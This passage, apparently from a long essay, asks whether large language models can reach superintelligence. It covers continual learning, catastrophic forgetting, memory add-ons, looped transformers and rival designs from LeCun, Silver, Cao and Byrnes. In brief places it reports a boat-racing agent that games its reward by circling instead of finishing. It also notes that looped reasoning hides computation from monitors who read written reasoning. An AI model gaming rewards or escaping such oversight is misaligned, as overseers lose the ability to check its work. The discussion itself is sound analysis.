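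Another possible reply is a loop in which the model works something out in its context, writes training examples based on it, and then trains on them. This is compatible with the argument, because the weights would change. The argument's conclusion is fairly narrow and doesn't settle whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that LLMs now learn by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and suspected that economics was holding back continual learning more than any technical limit. Another reader answered that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner. That claim is stronger than the original argument, in which AlphaZero, a product of reinforcement learning, is a model example of continual learning. The argument applies most directly to what a model can do after its training has stopped.

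The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show that this can include original work. But their new ideas are in established fields, and the argument is about a long series of ideas that depend on one another. Nobody has tested how far a frozen model can get with such a series.

### Keeping everything in view

The simplest substitute for learning is to leave everything the model has experienced in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, a month of experience comes to

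$$40{,}000 \times 30 = 1.2 \text{ million tokens}$$

and three years come to about 44 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that several models have windows of 1 to 2 million tokens. The largest of these would hold 50 days. The six months after which Patel values an editor would take about 7.3 million tokens, and three years would need a window 22 to 44 times as long as today's. These figures count only words. An editor also learns from many hours of footage, which takes far more room.

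Amodei described longer context windows as an engineering problem. A model keeps intermediate results in the chips' memory for every token in its context. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each, or 0.33 megabytes per token in total. The 44 million tokens in three years of text would take about 14 terabytes. A single user would then need roughly all the memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia chips of the generation that arrived in 2025. Newer models store much less per token and newer racks hold more, so a window that long may become practical fairly soon.

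Whether models can use so much text is less certain. Patel told Amodei that people report worse results as contexts get very long. Amodei thought this could happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports results on BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a long text. Large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which is three to six days of experience at 40,000 tokens a day. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models, but it shows that a model may accept far more text than it can reason about.

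Most products therefore keep notes and load only part of them. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which they read at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents read a file of instructions for each project. Retrieval systems search a database and paste the relevant passages into the context. When a long session fills the window, compaction replaces the history with a summary. Coding agents were already making good use of such records in early 2026. An agent starting a new project might look through the user's earlier projects and find that a dataset had needed an extra cleaning step two months before.

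Notes fail when they leave out something important. Patel found that after compaction, Claude Code would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. Much of what people learn is also hard to put into words, such as how a saxophonist controls their breath. Most of what matters in programming is already text, which may be why agents with notes do so well at it.

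A careful test is needed to tell whether an agent is learning from its notes or was already good at the tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks. After each task the agent can write or revise reusable instructions, and the benchmark compares its results with those of an agent that does each task separately. A stronger model should raise both scores, so only the difference between them measures learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) hides patterns in its tasks that no model could know from pretraining, so an agent can do better on later tasks only by discovering these patterns in earlier ones.

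### Why new training damages old knowledge

The alternative to keeping notes is to change the model's weights. Developers already do this when they release a new model every few months, but updating the weights more often runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what the network learned earlier.

Forgetting happens because the same weights store many different things. A toy network with two weights, which computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows this. With both weights at 1, the network has learned an old fact, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. A developer then trains it on a new fact, that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this input, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new fact right but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both facts, but training doesn't find them because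 nothing in the new data penalises a mistake on the old fact.

Developers can prevent this by mixing old material into the new training data, a method known as replay. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) notes that replay requires access to the original data and makes training much more expensive. A lab has its own data, so its main difficulty is the cost. But it need not start again from random weights, since, as a reader of Transformer's article noted, a developer can continue training an existing model and include some older data.

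Another remedy is to store new facts where they won't interfere with old ones. In the toy network, a third weight that only the new input activates could rise to 2, which would make the new fact right and leave the old one alone. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tried this on language models that have a large table of memory slots, of which each input uses only a few. When the model learned a new fact, training changed only the slots that the fact activated much more than ordinary text does. The researchers compared this with changing every weight and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They adjusted the methods to a similar level of new learning and then tested the models on general knowledge questions:

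| Method | Fall in the score on old knowledge | What would remain of a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing every weight | 89% | 5.5 |
| LoRA | 71% | 14.5 |
| Changing a few memory slots | 11% | 44.5 |

Later tests were less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion parameters and taught it to answer medical exam questions. Its score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of its older abilities changed by no more than about a point. LoRA and full finetuning, which changes every weight, taught it more medicine but clearly damaged the older abilities. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), by contrast, full finetuning taught the model little and still severely damaged its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Sparse memory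 reduces forgetting in all three papers, but the experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that it can also limit how much the model learns.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem catastrophic forgetting is. Transformer reports some evidence that it gets worse in larger LLMs. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who is building a different kind of agent, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Brains show that some cure exists. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

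Even if continuous updates didn't make a model forget what it had learned, a lab would have reasons to avoid them. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist. *Continual Learning in Token Space* summarises an article that gives two more reasons. Each stage of training requires carefully selecting data and testing the result, which a lab can't repeat every time an agent learns something. Millions of users also have different and often private experiences, which don't belong in one shared model. The article's one exception is the coding tool Cursor, which keeps training the model that suggests the next bit of code. That model learns which suggestions programmers in general accept, not what any one programmer prefers.

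### Weights that change while the model is working

Researchers at Google have built networks with a part that goes on learning during use. In their design Titans, a small memory network $M$ sits beside the main model. Its weights change as it reads:

$$S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \theta \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, and $\ell$ is the memory's error in recalling what goes with that input. A surprising input produces a large error and so a large change in the weights. $\theta$ sets the size of the change, $\eta$ determines how long a surprise keeps having an effect, and $\alpha$ makes old memories fade. The model learns what to store and what to forget during prior training.

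A successor, Hope, has several layers of memory that change at different speeds. Fast layers pick up new material and slow ones preserve it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned from text in its context largely lost the ability to translate the first language after learning the second. A model with three levels of memory translated the first almost as well as if it had never seen the second. After extra training for the BABILong test, Hope answered over 90% of the questions correctly with 10 million tokens of text, which is more than eight months of experience at 40,000 tokens a day.

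These models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's work was not a breakthrough and probably made the model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

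Cost is another obstacle. Providers keep LLMs cheap by processing many users' requests together, which works because everyone shares the same weights. If every user's copy changes, the provider loses most of that saving. LoRA avoids much of the problem because its add-ons are small. Where the model has a matrix of weights $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ contain 65,536 between them, which is 256 times fewer. The provider can keep one copy of $W$ for everyone and add each user's $BA$.

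It normally takes a training run to produce such an add-on. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network to produce it directly. This network reads a document once and outputs the weights for $B$ and $A$. The aim is that the altered model should answer questions without the document as the original model would with it:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W}(y \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_{W+\Delta}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

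In this formula, $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $\Delta$ the change to the weights. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. In tests with a single fact planted in a long text, the altered model recalled the fact almost perfectly for texts up to four times as long as the base model's maximum context.

By October 2026, researchers had extended the approach to a model of nearly commercial size. *Internalizer* (2026) turns documents of up to 4,096 tokens into add-ons for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. When predicting each token of an unseen document from the correct preceding text, the altered model got 84.9% right. The unaltered model, guessing from the same preceding text, got about 63%. If errors were independent, the altered model would get ten tokens in a row right about 20% of the time, and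 the unaltered model about 1%. So the altered model has absorbed much of the document but can't be relied on for exact wording. The researchers present the method as a basis for further work and have not yet measured how much it helps on real tasks.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tests a similar method. Its add-ons beat both a model without the document and earlier methods of this kind, but a model with the document in its context did better. At present, these methods mostly save the computation needed to reread a document. A document of 4,096 tokens is also only about a tenth of a day's experience. Three years of experience would fill more than 10,000 such documents, and the add-ons for all of them would have to work together without the interference that causes forgetting.

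### What arrived in 2026

Amodei said in 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In the February interview, Amodei said there was a good chance of it happening within a year or two. He also thought it might be unnecessary, because broad training plus learning within a long context may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He guessed, with about even odds, that an AI with six months' experience would be as good as Patel's human editor in one to three years.

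Anthropic has released a memory feature for agents that works with notes. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who says that agents now distil lessons from every session and make 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost. Companies choose such quotes for advertising, and this one leaves out how many errors there were to begin with and whether they were all of one kind. Still, an agent with notes plausibly stops repeating known mistakes. Anthropic (2026) has also presented "dreaming", a process that checks and enriches an agent's memory between sessions.

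Tests suggest that a large gap remains in continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested eleven versions of leading models, in 17 configurations, on a fixed series of office-style tasks. The models' weights stayed frozen, but they could keep notes and other reusable material from one task to the next. The paper concluded that continual learning is still a key challenge for such agents. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), participants discussed what technical obstacle might explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalisation and unsolved continual learning, though he thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with his choice of obstacles.

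Whether Douglas was right depends on whether memory kept as notes counts as satisfying. Patel's December 2025 forecast has held up better. He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. Amodei's deadline has not yet passed.

### How much data does a person get?

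At 40,000 tokens a day, a 20-year-old would have taken in about 290 million tokens. The largest training sets of 2024 held around 15 trillion tokens, or about 50,000 times as many. Small children don't read or think at that rate, so the real ratio is probably higher.

The comparison is partly unfair to LLMs, because they learn more from all that text than any person knows. Comparing a single skill avoids this problem. In 2019, AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. That is about 2,600 times as much practice as a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to 23 years. AlphaStar is an old program and not an LLM, but the size of this gap is typical of those that worry sceptics.

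Some people think the gap shrinks once sensory data is counted. Dearnaley guesses that people learn perhaps a hundred times as much from their senses as from language. That would give the 20-year-old the equivalent of 29 billion tokens and lower the ratio from 50,000 to about 500. But much of this extra data may not matter for abstract thought, since people blind from birth receive far less of it and learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else. A lifetime of seeing and touching also can't explain why someone needs only an afternoon to learn new software.

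Amodei puts more emphasis on evolution. An LLM starts from random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions with particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and an individual's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, comparing pretraining with childhood alone is a mistake, because evolution gives a baby some of what an LLM has to get from pretraining.

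Evolution can't have passed on much knowledge, though. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte, compared with roughly 60,000 gigabytes for 15 trillion tokens of text. That leaves room for instincts, a layout for the brain and a good way of learning. On one view, about 90% of the brain starts out more or less blank. So evolution may explain why people learn from so little data, but mainly by having given brains a better learning method, which engineers would still have to find or do without. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that brains generalise well because they are enormous networks that make large adjustments on small, varied sets of data, though he rates his own hypothesis as unlikely.

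LLMs can already pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in their context, sometimes about as efficiently as a person. Amodei recalls that even early models, shown a list of houses with their sizes and prices, could continue the pattern. Learning is inefficient mostly when it requires changing the weights. Methods such as *Doc-to-LoRA* try to turn what a model learns from one reading into a lasting change, which makes them interesting for data efficiency as well as memory.

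Greenblatt argues that a model that learned as well as a person from the same data and computation could become vastly superhuman almost at once. He estimates that a human brain performs very roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations over a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, about 3,300 times as many. He infers that models will either keep learning less efficiently than people for some time or match them only by using far more computation on each example.

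### Where nobody can make more data

A lab can make up for poor data efficiency wherever it can produce more data. If a model needs a thousand times as many programming problems as a person, a computer can generate and check them. Producing more data is much harder for work that depends on particular people, places or rare events.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that one of her tasks was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel drew the opposite lesson, because each lab prepares slides in its own way and every day brings other small tasks of this kind. Building a training process for each one would be impractical. If the biologist learned the task from 50 slides and a model needed a thousand times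 as many, a lab that made 500 slides a year would need a century to produce them.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that a person should be compared with all of a model's copies together. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, but 10,000 copies are working and sharing what they learn through training. They gather 10,000 years of experience in a year, so they learn the job ten times as fast as a person does. Pooling experience works well for tasks that many customers share, such as bookkeeping. Patel expects the benefit to shrink as copies multiply, because the millionth AI consultant will seldom meet anything important that the others have missed. Pooling also helps little with a skill that only one lab needs, and confidentiality often prevents it. For example, few psychotherapists could share recordings of their sessions.

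The same commenter gave winning a war as an example of a skill that copies can't learn together, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Competition causes a milder form of the problem. When opponents respond to a model by changing their strategy, the old data becomes less useful, and the model has to adapt from the few cases it has seen since.

People have little direct experience of such things either. Few generals fight more than one or two wars, so they rely on history, exercises and reasoning from other subjects. An LLM can use all of these and knows far more history than any general, so it won't necessarily do worse than people even if it learns inefficiently. But any advantage would have to come from skills it learned elsewhere, and it is still unclear how well those carry over.

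## How hard would it be to add what is missing?

LLMs still learn poorly from experience, and the argument that engineers will soon fix this rests mostly on precedent. Critics have said before that LLMs lacked something essential, and developers have then added it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives long chains of reasoning as an example. How reassuring or alarming this record is depends on what the fixes were, how long they took, and which problems stayed unsolved.

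### Five gaps and how long they took to close

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the model added two-digit numbers correctly every time but five-digit numbers only about one time in ten. In 2023 developers let models write and run short programs, so the computer could do the arithmetic. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or a few pages of text. In February 2024 Google announced a model that accepted a million.

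Reasoning took longer to add. In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a lecture that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive thinking but lacked the slow, deliberate kind. Researchers found in 2022 that LLMs solved more problems when prompted to write out their steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this routinely, and released it as o1 in September 2024.

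Agents now finish many tasks that take a person more than a day, although LeCun had argued by 2023 that small errors would accumulate and ruin any long piece of work.

The most recent case, and the quickest, is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that leading models nearly matched people on the first version but did far worse on the second and third. It concluded that neither more computing power nor new mechanisms would be enough alone. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9% on the third version. Its previous model had scored 7.8%, according to Raschka.

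| Gap | Pointed out | Closed | Wait | What still falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years | The model needs a tool |
| Short context | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years | Reasoning over very long texts |
| Deliberate reasoning | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years | Judging work that has no clear answer |
| Long tasks | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years | Dependable results on messy work |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months | Unfamiliar problems at work |

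Raschka's account of how models learn to operate a computer shows why optimists regard such work as ordinary engineering. The model gets a task and a screenshot and chooses a click or keystroke. Software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task succeeds or fails. A grader then rewards success. OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Macs for this training. Developers use the same reinforcement learning for mathematics, so extending it to a new practice environment took money and effort but no new theory of intelligence.

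### What a list of successes leaves out

If developers close the easy gaps first, a list of closed gaps will look encouraging however hard the others are. A fair estimate has to include the time people have already spent waiting for the rest. If every gap had the same constant chance of closing each year, the standard estimate of the average wait would be

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\text{years waited for closed gaps} + \text{years waited so far for open gaps}}{\text{number of closed gaps}}$$

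The five waits in the table total 15.5 years and average 3.1. Catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to continual learning, has been known since 1989. Adding those 37 years brings the total to 52.5 years and the average to 10.5.

That is too pessimistic in one respect, because hardly anybody was working on forgetting in large language models before 2020. If we count only the six years since then, the average falls to 4.3 years. Five hand-picked gaps are no basis for a forecast, but the exercise shows how much the average depends on one old problem and on when we start counting. The calculation also assumes that all gaps are equally hard, which sceptics deny.

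Some of the fixes are also narrower than the original complaints. That hardly matters for arithmetic, because a model that uses a calculator solves its user's problem even though the network itself can't add. It matters more for memory, because a window of a million tokens gives a model room for old conversations but not an experienced colleague's knowledge. Reliability has also been only partly fixed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, guessed in 2023 that if LLMs disappointed economically, unreliability would be the reason. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and Google suggest that unreliability is still a problem at the 80% level, although agents can now work for hours.

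Models can also improve on a benchmark faster than they improve at the ability it was meant to measure. Raschka calls GPT-6 Astra the best model he has used, but notes that its lead on a broad index of coding tasks is not large. If the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 reflected an equally large gain in the general ability to handle new situations, we would expect a bigger improvement in everyday programming, which is full of them. The result does refute the claim that LLMs could never solve such puzzles.

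### Looped transformers

GPT-6 Astra may also contain a change to the network itself. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights, so the number of blocks limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before producing a token. A looped transformer sends the token through some of the blocks again, using the same weights. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, which runs 22 blocks twice and so gets the depth of 44 blocks while storing the weights of 22.

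Researchers published the idea in 2018. It took years to catch on because looping saves memory for weights but not computation. Two passes through 22 blocks take about as much computation as one pass through 44 different blocks, and the larger set of weights can store more knowledge. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that a model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops should therefore be compared with an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters. In such comparisons, adding parameters usually worked better than looping.

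They found a way round this that depends largely on hardware. The computation per token grows roughly as

$$C \propto L D^2 R$$

where $L$ is the number of stored layers, $D$ is their width and $R$ is the number of passes. They started with an ordinary design of 48 layers, halved it to 24 and ran each layer twice, which leaves $C$ unchanged. But training now needed only half the memory for intermediate results. With the memory they saved, they processed more text at once, which kept the chips busier, and they used the time this saved to enlarge the model to 27 wider layers. The enlarged model does 42% more computation per token in about the same training time, and it clearly outperformed an ordinary model with the same training budget.

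Studies disagree on how much computing power looped models save. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, SMELT, in which both kinds of model had the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. In that comparison, looping saved an estimated 6.8% to 18% of training computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that ordinary progress makes algorithms about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the SMELT saving equals between three weeks and a little over two months of progress.

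Looping also doesn't address the largest gaps. In another study that Raschka summarises, it improved a model's performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much knowledge the model could store. So looping gives a model more computation for each token but doesn't help it form long-term memories.

Nobody has confirmed whether Astra uses looping. Two days before the release, The Information, a technology publication, reported that it does. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a model that loops twice or one with twice as many ordinary blocks. Raschka thinks some form of looping is highly likely, but attributes most of Astra's improvement to better data and training.

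The report caused alarm because developers monitor agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and a loop does some of the reasoning without writing it down. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might use far more looping. Pachocki said that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor written reasoning. So a lab may know how to add a missing part and still have good reasons to limit its use.

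### How many big ideas are left?

OpenAI's leaders have the most confidence in the present recipe. Pachocki attributes modern AI's abilities mostly to large-scale prediction. Greg Brockman goes further. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Brockman was presenting a product, and even on his view superintelligence would still be some way off.

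Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a view close to the middle. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He now thinks "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This is notable because his 2012 work on the image-recognition network AlexNet helped persuade the field that scale matters. He and Hassabis both accept that claim (c), which concerns an LLM with new parts, could be true. They disagree with Pachocki about whether finding those parts will take discoveries or just more of the same work.

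Surveys suggest that Brockman is in a minority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of whom worked in universities and 19% in companies.

The question's wording makes this result weaker evidence of scepticism than it seems. "Scaling up" leaves out new ideas, so a researcher who expects LLMs with continual learning to reach AGI in five years could answer "very unlikely". "Current AI approaches" includes more than LLMs, and the question does not cover how hard the missing parts would be to find. The answers also predate most of the progress described here. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists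 the weaknesses the AAAI panel identified, including long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past episodes and causal reasoning. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but continual learning remains unsolved.

The question was still open in 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* called it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Genewein and colleagues see "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning and today's tools will not reach human-level AGI without further ingredients. Neither paper includes a poll, so it is unclear how many of the 76% have changed their minds.

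### Three attempts to build something else

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 after many years as its chief AI scientist, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. He has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how the system's surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

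Video shows why he would not build one by predicting raw data. A system that must predict every pixel of a street scene spends most of its effort on leaves and reflections. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses what it sees into a summary and then predicts the next summary. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\lVert g(f(x), a) - f(y) \rVert$$

where $x$ is the present scene, $a$ is an action, $y$ is the scene that follows, $f$ produces the summaries and $g$ makes the prediction. Training must also prevent $f$ from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero and the model useless. An agent with a good $g$ could try out actions in its head and choose the one that leads closest to its goal.

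So far, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Transformer notes that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Other companies' world models generate whole scenes, but agents can explore the scenes from Google's Genie 3 for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2. These models also need first-person video of everyday life, which is so scarce that startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook.

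LLMs may already contain partial world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although they never showed it the board, the network formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, a network gave almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. Predicting text can therefore produce a world model, but a network can give good answers even when its model is flawed. LeCun's case is strongest for robots and physical work, and weakest for mathematics and programming, where LLMs have advanced furthest.

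David Silver objects to training on human data. He led the reinforcement learning programme at DeepMind from 2013 and worked on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess well enough to beat the best chess engine. His company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April 2026, aims to build systems that acquire their intelligence from experience, whereas an LLM uses reinforcement learning to refine what it learned from text. Such a system would inherit none of our misconceptions, but it would have to discover for itself what an LLM gets from pretraining, including language.

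Ineffable has no product yet, so the evidence for Silver's approach is still mainly AlphaZero and its relatives. Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which much of life lacks. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents playing a boat-racing game could score points by hitting targets, and they learned to drive in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. A general learner would need a reward that it can't exploit like this, for activities as varied as running a hospital and inventing a theory. Silver's approach could remove the human ceiling completely, but nobody has shown how it would begin outside games and similar environments.

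Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks LLMs cannot invent truly new concepts. He compares an LLM to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. He argues that people keep revising a network of concepts, and that a machine should do the same with explicit symbols it can rearrange after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines this symbolic machinery with an LLM, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, so his proposal is a version of claim (c).

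The company's best-known demonstration is a design for a strong, flexible, light sheet with layers of scales like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a design that looked similar to them, and scientists have published on such structures for decades. The example is therefore no evidence that the symbols helped. Cao's premise also looks weaker after the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, whose construction a specialist called completely new. Cao could reply that a new construction in an established field is not a new concept on the scale of entropy or number, and no test has settled that.

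Brockman runs a company that depends on LLMs succeeding, and LeCun, Silver and Cao run companies that depend on LLMs being insufficient. Their track records are a reason to take their proposals seriously, but none of their systems yet does general intellectual work better than an LLM. The big labs are also working on world models and reinforcement learning. If one of these ideas succeeds, it may first appear as another component of ChatGPT or Gemini.

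### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, is deeply sceptical of LLMs but expects superintelligence to arrive very suddenly. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or software developers add. He states this as a belief and does not defend it in the essay. His argument is about what he thinks will replace LLMs.

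Byrnes describes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning machine made of about 100 million repeating units, whose connections start out random. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution changed rather little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. They don't need a redesigned brain for each new job, and can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice.

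Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that brains have and LLMs lack. In his view, LLM developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and tedious work, building a practice environment for one skill after another. OpenAI's roomful of Macs would be an example, since an AI with the missing core could work out how to use a Mac by itself.

He also guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so such an AI would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about $10^{15}$ operations a second, would do a little over half of that in two weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford such training, and governments that monitor only giant data centres would miss most of them.

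Byrnes estimates that getting from the first clearly promising version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, by comparison, assumes millions of person-years for the same step with LLMs. Byrnes argues that LLMs become useful quickly by imitating people, but then need some other way to go further. A brain-like AI would have to reach that level through its own learning, as AlphaZero did, so the hard part would be over by the time it did anything impressive. Engineers could then give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

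Byrnes puts this in terms of a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to improve explosively usually think that recalcitrance is high but that AI researchers will supply even more optimisation power. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low with the right design, so progress will be sudden even if optimisation power doesn't grow. He estimates that this progress would take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. In 2025, he estimated that the design itself was probably 5 to 25 years away.

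The brain is good evidence that a more data-efficient learner is possible, but much weaker evidence that one is easy to find. A short genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not the time needed to discover them, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes accepts that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. He replies that some simple ideas take a long time to find, and mentions wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize.

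AI has since settled several famous open problems in mathematics. This supports Byrnes's point that a problem everyone has failed to solve for generations can still be solved. But it counts against his prediction that LLMs will remain research tools in the same category as search engines, and that people will therefore make the discovery. He also wrote that imitation naturally limits LLMs to existing human knowledge, but in mathematics, at least, systems built on LLMs have gone beyond it. If LLMs can find new proofs, they might also find a better learning algorithm, which is claim (d). Byrnes says he would hardly mind being wrong about who finds it, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

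### Would the first version already be good?

A critic commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new design may come but argues that it would arrive more gradually than the post predicts. The critic expects somebody to have a worse version that needs far more computation before anyone has the complete algorithm. A lab with a large data centre could make that version useful more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers would also combine it with LLMs or train it partly by imitation, because that would bring results sooner.

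The commenter points out that LLMs also have a fairly simple core. A 30-page guide could explain most of it, yet it took years of research to get from the basic idea to current models. Chess and Go programs also took years to improve from good amateur to champion level. Byrnes had challenged his opponents to name the bottleneck that would slow down a brain-like AI, and the commenter names computational efficiency. The first version to match top experts might use 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take much more research.

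The two sets of guesses can be compared. The commenter expects each tenfold increase in computation to add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, measured on the spread among people, around the level of top humans. Going three standard deviations beyond the best human would then take

$$10^{3/1.2} \approx 316$$

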